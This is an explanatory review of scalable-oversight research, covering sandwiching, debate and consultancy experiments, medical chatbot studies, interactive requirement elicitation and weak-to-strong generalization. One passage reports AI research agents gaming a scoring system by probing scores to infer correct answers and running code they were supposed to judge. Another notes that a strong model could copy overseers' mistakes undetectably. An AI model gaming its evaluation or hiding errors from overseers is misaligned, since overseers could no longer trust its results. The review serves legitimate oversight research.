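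Recchia and colleagues found no overall advantage for either form of help. They stressed that they had tested simple methods on two-choice questions, and that their results were therefore weak evidence about scalable oversight in general. Their more lasting contribution is the stricter standard that an oversight method should do better than what they call open consultancy, in which the model argues for whichever answer it chooses. They knew of no published experiment in which a method had met this standard with human judges and a frontier model.

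### Debate with human judges

Bowman's participants had to think of their own challenges to the model, but in a debate, a second model arguing the other side can supply them. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) tested this with QuALITY questions, each reduced to the right answer and the most tempting wrong one. Two copies of GPT-4 Turbo had the story and argued for opposite answers over three rounds. The human judges never saw the story, but a tool marked which of the debaters' quotations came from it.

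Judges answered correctly 88% of the time with debate, 78% with consultancy, and 60% with no help. In consultancy, a single model argues for an answer that the researchers assign to it. The researchers recruited 30 judges and kept 21, selecting them for agreement with one another and the quality of their explanations.

People who could read the story had scored 89% in earlier work. Measured against that score, debate recovered about 97% of the gap. But Khan and colleagues regarded 89% as a lower bound, because they had kept only questions that every reader without a time limit had answered correctly. If readers would have answered every question correctly, debate recovered 70% of the gap.

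This result is far better than Bowman's, but the problem is narrower. Any of the judges could have understood the missing text if they had been given it, whereas a patient with a medical textbook still can't evaluate a diagnosis. The quotation tool also gave the judges facts that neither debater could fake.

Consultancy is also a weak baseline. The consultant argues for the wrong answer half the time, so a judge who always believes it scores 50%. This makes deference useless, which is an advantage, but a real assistant usually gives its best answer. Outperforming consultancy is therefore much easier than passing the test that Recchia and colleagues proposed.

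Two later studies did not use a hidden story. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) recruited 68 people, half with mainstream views on COVID-19 and half with skeptical ones, to judge factual claims about the disease. Two copies of GPT-4o debated each claim, citing sources. Judges' accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% across 448 debates but fell from 61.4% to 60.0% across 448 consultancy sessions. Judges who started with the right answer abandoned it about half the time when a consultant argued for a falsehood.

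Debate beat consultancy by about 15 percentage points among people with mainstream views. Among skeptics, the lead was under 5 points and not statistically significant, partly because skeptics also improved with consultancy.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) used a much stronger debater, Claude Opus 4.5. Its 507 participants judged claims about little-known scientific and technological developments, such as mirror life. About half the participants in each condition began with a mistaken general belief about the topic. Debate raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while accuracy under consultancy changed little, from 51.3% to 48.8%.

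The judges improved, but they finished less than eight percentage points above the 50% expected from guessing between two answers. Combining several judges' answers after the debate, weighted by confidence, worked better, with accuracy rising from 45.8% to 65.3%. Letting the judges discuss the debate with one another did not improve accuracy further. Confidence was also a useful indicator of accuracy. In a pool that included judges from the discussion groups, those who were at least 75% confident were right 74% of the time.

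Neither study measured how well experts would do. Assuming experts would have answered every question correctly, debate recovered about 19% of the gap for Rahman's judges and 28% for Carro's, compared with 70% for Khan's on the same assumption. The tasks differ too much for an exact comparison, but a likely reason for the drop is that Khan's judges had verified quotations from the one text that settled each question. When judges in the later studies heard a good argument on each side, they had no such way to choose between them.

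### Lay people asking for health advice

In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (2026), a large randomized study, Bean, Payne and colleagues tested whether chatbots help the public make medical decisions. The study put people in almost exactly the position Cotra describes in her health example, but it was not designed as a sandwiching experiment. Participants were looking for advice and were not asked to supervise or improve the model.

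Three doctors wrote ten scenarios and agreed on the right response to each, on a five-point scale from self-care to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that might explain the symptoms. The researchers assigned 1,298 people in the UK to one of four groups. Three groups used a chatbot based on GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, and the fourth used whatever they normally would at home, mostly search engines and trusted health websites.

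When the researchers gave the models the full scenarios, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right response in 56.3%. People using the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right response in fewer than 44.2%. The fourth group chose the right response about as often as these people and named relevant conditions significantly more often. If one applies the sandwiching measure anyway, the chatbots recovered none of the gap between lay people and doctors.

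Much of the knowledge was lost in conversation. In 16 of the 30 transcripts the researchers read closely, the person left important information out of their first message. The models' replies still included a relevant condition in roughly two thirds to three quarters of all conversations. But they usually included wrong ones as well, and people were little better than chance at picking among them. Two people described the symptoms of a brain hemorrhage in very similar words, yet one received advice from the model to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

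This is nearly the opposite of the problem in Recchia's second experiment, where people trusted wrong answers too much. Here, someone who pasted in the whole scenario and copied the reply would have done far better than the typical participant. Real patients have no written scenario to paste in, so the models' solo score overstates how well a patient could do with their help. The models also date from 2024. Bean and colleagues expected newer ones to do better on medical tests but did not know whether users would benefit.

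They also repeated the study with a language model playing the patient. The simulated patients did better than the real ones, naming a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases. Their performance on particular scenarios poorly predicted where real people would struggle.

That is a warning for oversight research, which increasingly uses simulated participants. In *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight*, Zhou, Xi and colleagues (2026) applied the sandwiching design to drawing up the requirements for a website, a fuzzier task than answering multiple-choice questions. Their system asks the user a long series of simple questions, the kind of help that Wentworth's business owner lacked. With GPT-5, the finished documents met 67% of the intended requirements, compared with 50% after an ordinary conversation. But in the main tests, one model played the non-expert and another graded the documents.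 Human users and judges took part only in smaller checks.

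## Experiments in which models stand in for people

### A weak model as the overseer

In 2022 Samuel Bowman, who was then preparing the first sandwiching experiment, wrote on the Alignment Forum that setting up such an experiment with people usually took several weeks, and that researchers might need many attempts to find a kind of help that worked. He suggested trying out ideas first with artificial sandwiching, in which a weaker model takes the place of the non-expert and a test would take only a few hours. For example, a small model could judge a debate between two larger ones, or a model limited to short passages could question one that can process a whole document.

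Bowman also noted that such a test might show very little, because a small and a large version of the same chat assistant may differ only in ability, with no conflict between their aims. The small one's best strategy would then be to copy the large one's answer, which would earn a good score without any oversight.

Researchers can get around this by creating a conflict. One commenter proposed having a weak chess program take advice from a strong one that researchers have altered to sometimes recommend bad moves. Debate doesn't need this alteration, because one debater has to defend a wrong answer.

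*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) reports debates like this, run at Google DeepMind on nine sets of two-choice questions. Gemini 1.5 Pro argued both sides, and the judges were Gemma 7B, GPT-3.5, Gemini 1.0 Pro and Gemini 1.5 Pro itself. In some tasks, only the debaters could see the article that contained the answer, as in the experiment by Khan and colleagues. In those tasks, debate made every judge more accurate than it was alone, except Gemma 7B, the weakest. But all the judges were more accurate when the researchers gave them the article than when they judged a debate.

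The other tasks had no hidden article, so the judges lacked skill rather than information, and most of the benefit disappeared. On text questions in subjects such as mathematics, logic and science, GPT-3.5 did slightly better than when it answered alone, Gemini 1.0 Pro had no statistically significant gain, and Gemma 7B did worse. Gemini 1.5 Pro also did worse, but it was as strong as the debaters, so it didn't test oversight by a weaker judge. The benefit to human judges dropped similarly between Khan's debates about hidden stories and the later debates about factual claims.

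Debate beat consultancy on every task when the researchers assigned the consultant's answer, as Khan's team had. Kenton and colleagues also tried open consultancy, in which the consultant chooses its own answer. This is harder for debate to beat, and Recchia and colleagues later recommended it as the comparison. The consultant chose correctly on 84% of the text questions without an article and 88% of those with an article hidden from the judges, and the judges usually accepted its answer. They were more accurate with open consultancy than with debate on the questions with hidden articles, and debate at best matched it on the text questions without articles.

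Debate's advantage came when the stronger model had picked the wrong answer. Judges caught many more of these errors, though they also rejected more right answers. This could be worthwhile if developers use the verdicts for training, since a judge who accepts every answer also rewards the wrong ones. But Kenton and colleagues only prompted their models to debate and didn't train them on the verdicts.

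Model judges may also be poor substitutes for people, so when a debate fails with a model as judge, the judge may be the cause. Kenton and colleagues suspected that training had prepared their judges to answer questions directly but not to weigh arguments. Asking the judges to reason step by step before deciding tended to hurt or make no difference. Carro and colleagues found that debate helped human judges but not weaker models.

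### Getting a user's wishes into the model

Another commenter told Bowman that debates over multiple-choice questions leave out the interesting part of sandwiching, which is getting information about a person's goals into a model that is better at the task. The website experiment by Zhou and colleagues includes this part. The stronger model has not been told what the user wants, so copying it can't solve the task.

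The researchers collected material from real websites and had language models write a detailed requirements document for each, which served as the user's hidden intention. The model being supervised received only a short request, such as one for a recipe-sharing site, and had to write its own document. The score was the share of the hidden document's individual requirements that the new one met.

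In the new method, the model divides the job into a tree with five main branches: the product overview, core functions, technical requirements such as speed, business rules and user experience. It then works through the tree one small topic at a time. The user mostly picks from a list or ranks options, but can also answer "don't care" or "don't know". After each topic, the model summarizes the user's preferences and revises the rest of the tree. For instance, if a user wants alerts only for serious problems, later questions can take that into account.

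Zhou and colleagues compared this with ordinary chat and with coding tools that wrote the document straight from the request. These were the scores on 37 test cases:

| Model writing the document | No conversation | Ordinary chat | Tree of questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.481 | 0.503 | 0.670 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.597 | 0.565 | 0.618 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.464 | 0.359 | 0.554 |

The tree did best with all three models, but the size of the gain is less certain. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, the full interview scored only two percentage points higher than a tool that asked no questions. The GPT-5 gain may be overstated. Under ordinary chat, GPT-5's scores for the five parts of the document average 0.569, but the reported overall score is 0.503. The tree's five scores do average the reported 0.670. If 0.569 is the right figure for chat, the tree's improvement over it is about 18% rather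 than 33%.

DeepSeek-R1 played the user in these tests. GPT-5 and Claude were unsuitable because neither would act like a non-expert who doesn't know or doesn't care. To check the simulation, the researchers gave human annotators the hidden document and an unfinished conversation and asked them for the user's next answer. The annotators agreed with one another 72% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 agreed with them 68% of the time.

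This is good evidence that the simulated user answers as a person would with a complete written account of what they wanted. Most people who want a website don't have such an account and may leave out important facts, as the patients did in the study by Bean and colleagues. A client who has never thought about business rules might answer a long list of questions about them carelessly, and the method would build those answers into the result.

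The tests with real people were too small to settle this. One hired non-expert worked through ten cases with GPT-5, again from requirements the researchers supplied. The scores rose as the person answered more questions, but there was no comparison with ordinary chat.

The grading has more support. Three models agreed on 87% to 90% of judgments, and human annotators called only 0.5% of the requirements on the grading lists unreasonable. The researchers also had Claude Opus 4.5 build websites from the documents. A model judge gave the sites 0.656 with the tree and 0.338 without any conversation. Human judges, who scored only the sites that ran, also preferred those made with the tree, but they gave those made without conversation a higher score than the model had, 0.453.

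Zhou and colleagues then trained the model that asks the questions, which brings the experiment closer to Cotra's design. They first used only the simulated user's reactions, penalizing questions that got the answer "don't care". With GPT-5 writing the documents, this raised the average score from 0.616 to 0.629. Adding rewards based on the hidden document raised it to 0.659, but those rewards give the training process the expert's standard, which Cotra's rule forbids. The user's reactions, which the rule permits, therefore produced less than a third of the total improvement.

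### Learning from a weak supervisor's mistakes

Debate and the tree of questions are both meant to improve the overseer's judgments. A different approach is to train a strong model on an overseer's poor judgments and see whether the model can still do better than the overseer. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) tested this at OpenAI in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, using models from the GPT-4 family. The largest took about ten million times as much computing power to train as the smallest.

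Burns and colleagues trained a small model on correct answers and had it label new examples, some of which it got wrong. Then they trained a large model on those labels. For comparison, they trained another copy of the large model on correct answers. This copy stands in for Cotra's expert-trained model, which Bowman and colleagues had left out. The gap recovered is the share of the performance difference between the small model and this copy that the large model makes up when it learns from the small model's labels.

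The results depended heavily on the task:

| Task | Gap recovered with ordinary training | What improved it |
|---|---|---|
| 22 sets of language questions | Over 20% even with very weak supervisors, and often over 50% for the largest students | Rewarding the student's confidence in its own answers |
| Chess puzzles | Near zero with the weakest supervisors, and sometimes over 40% when the models were closer in size | Training a series of models, each on labels from the one before |
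| Predicting which chatbot reply people prefer | About 10%, and almost never over 20% | Extra training on the task's text without labels |

Rewarding confidence had the largest effect. In ordinary training, the student is penalized whenever it disagrees with a label. Burns and colleagues added a term that rewards it for committing to its own prediction even when the label differs. With the weakest supervisor and the strongest student, this raised the typical share of the performance gap recovered on language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%. The method works if the student is usually right when it disagrees with the label. That is reasonable to assume for a grammar question, but not if the model disagrees because it is pursuing something its overseers don't want.

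Results were worst on the task closest to how companies train chatbots, so Burns and colleagues concluded that ordinary RLHF would probably perform poorly for superhuman models without further work.

It is odd that the student improves on its supervisor, since it is trained to copy it. With unlimited labels, it should learn to copy perfectly and do no better than the supervisor. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) offers an explanation in a simple linear model, where a limited number of labels keeps the student from reproducing its supervisor exactly. This can help even if the two have the same structure. *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory* (Oliveira and Paquette, 2026) showed that in another simplified setting, a type of two-layer network, the student's error can shrink as the square of the supervisor's.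 Cutting the supervisor's error to a tenth would then cut the student's to about a hundredth. With other targets or training times, the improvement can be smaller or absent.

People's mistakes may be much easier for a student model to learn than a small model's. A model trained on a huge amount of human writing is very good at predicting what people will say, including when they are wrong. It could learn to give the answer its overseers would give, even when that answer is wrong, and they couldn't detect this by checking its answers against their labels. Burns and colleagues listed this as a major difference between their experiment and the real problem. They also noted that the strong models had already read human-level work on these tasks, which might make the ability unusually easy to bring out. A future model would have no examples of superhuman work to read, because nobody has written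 any.

Later researchers have tried to close the remaining gap. The method in *Trust Functions* (2026), for instance, learns which of the weak teacher's labels to trust. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (April 2026), Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave the problem to nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6, which proposed methods, ran experiments and shared their findings. The teacher was a Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters, and the student was one with 4 billion. Two of the researchers had spent seven days adjusting four existing methods and recovered 23% of the gap on a test of chat preferences. The copies of Claude recovered 97% within five days, for about $18,000.

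The agents had more time than this suggests. They worked a combined 800 hours, while two people working around the clock would have had 336. More seriously, they could submit predictions as often as they liked and get back a score based on the correct answers. Some used the scores to work out the answers, by changing one prediction and seeing whether the score rose. Others found that the most common answer to a math problem was usually right, or ran the code they were supposed to judge. The researchers disqualified the cheating they found. But even the agents that didn't cheat chose methods by scoring them against the correct answers, which people overseeing a superhuman model wouldn't have.

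Results on other tasks are therefore more informative. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), the best method recovered 94% of the gap on math and 47% on coding, where the researchers changed only its settings. The second-best recovered 75% on math and made coding worse. A method the team tried on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's own training system produced no significant improvement. Anthropic calls this the agents' most effective method, but Wen and colleagues identify it as one that had recovered 78% in the original test, so the best method may not have been tested at that scale.

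### When no expert is better than the model

Experiments like these can continue as long as someone knows the right answers. Sandwiching also needs experts who are better than the model, and such experts are getting harder to find.

In 2023 David Rein and colleagues, including Bowman, published GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions for research on oversight. They wanted questions that skilled non-experts could not answer even with the web. Steel.dev gives the scores from that time as 34% for non-experts, 39% for the best version of GPT-4 and 65% for experts with PhDs in the field, or 74% after discounting mistakes the experts later recognized. The model scored between the two groups, as Cotra had wanted, but a non-expert who copied its answers would have closed only 16% of the gap to the experts' 65%.

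The newest scores are for GPQA Diamond, a 198-question subset. GPT-6 Astra scores 96.3% on Artificial Analysis' *GPQA Diamond Benchmark*. Vals AI's *GPQA Diamond* page, where the top score was about 95% in September 2026, no longer adds new models because the test is too easy for them. Copying GPT-6 Astra's answers would now recover about 200% of the gap between the original groups, so the percentage recovered is no longer a meaningful measure here. Answers can still be graded against the key, but the model gets only about seven questions wrong, too few to test whether non-experts can catch its errors.

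Researchers could use an older model, though that would test oversight of a system much less capable than those now in use, or they could look for harder tasks. Epoch AI, which also considers GPQA saturated, suggests tasks that involve images, take longer or are harder to grade. These would suit sandwiching as long as experts are better at them than models. After that, researchers would need something like the three checks Cotra suggested in 2021 for a model that outperforms every expert.

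None of the human experiments described earlier gave experts and ordinary people the same help and compared the models they trained. Burns and colleagues provide a rough version of this comparison with models, because they trained the same students under supervisors of different strengths. On many language tasks, students rewarded for confidence recovered nearly the whole gap even under the weakest supervisors, so the supervisor's ability hardly mattered. It mattered a great deal on chess with ordinary training. By Cotra's standard, rewarding confidence passes on those language tasks and ordinary training fails on chess.

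Cotra's second check was hindsight, and *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) proposes something similar for research. Non-experts working with AI agents would tackle problems that scientists solved after the model's training data ended, so the model could not have read the solutions. The researchers would then see which ways of organizing and reviewing the work led to the correct results. Older models would allow more of these tests because more problems have been solved since their training. But unlike Cotra's example of stock prices, these tests need problems that someone has already solved, so they can't show how a method does on problems that are beyond human researchers.

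The third was to inspect the model. Google DeepMind researchers tried this in 2023 with AlphaZero, the company's chess program. They searched its internal activity for ideas that were missing from human games and chose positions that illustrated them. Four top grandmasters tried some of the positions, studied AlphaZero's moves, and then did better on new positions based on the same ideas. Some of the gain may have come from practice, but the result suggests that experts can learn from a model far better than they are. This is unusually safe in chess, because AlphaZero's record of wins shows that its ideas are good. A doctor who learned a new idea from a medical model would still have to find out whether it was true.
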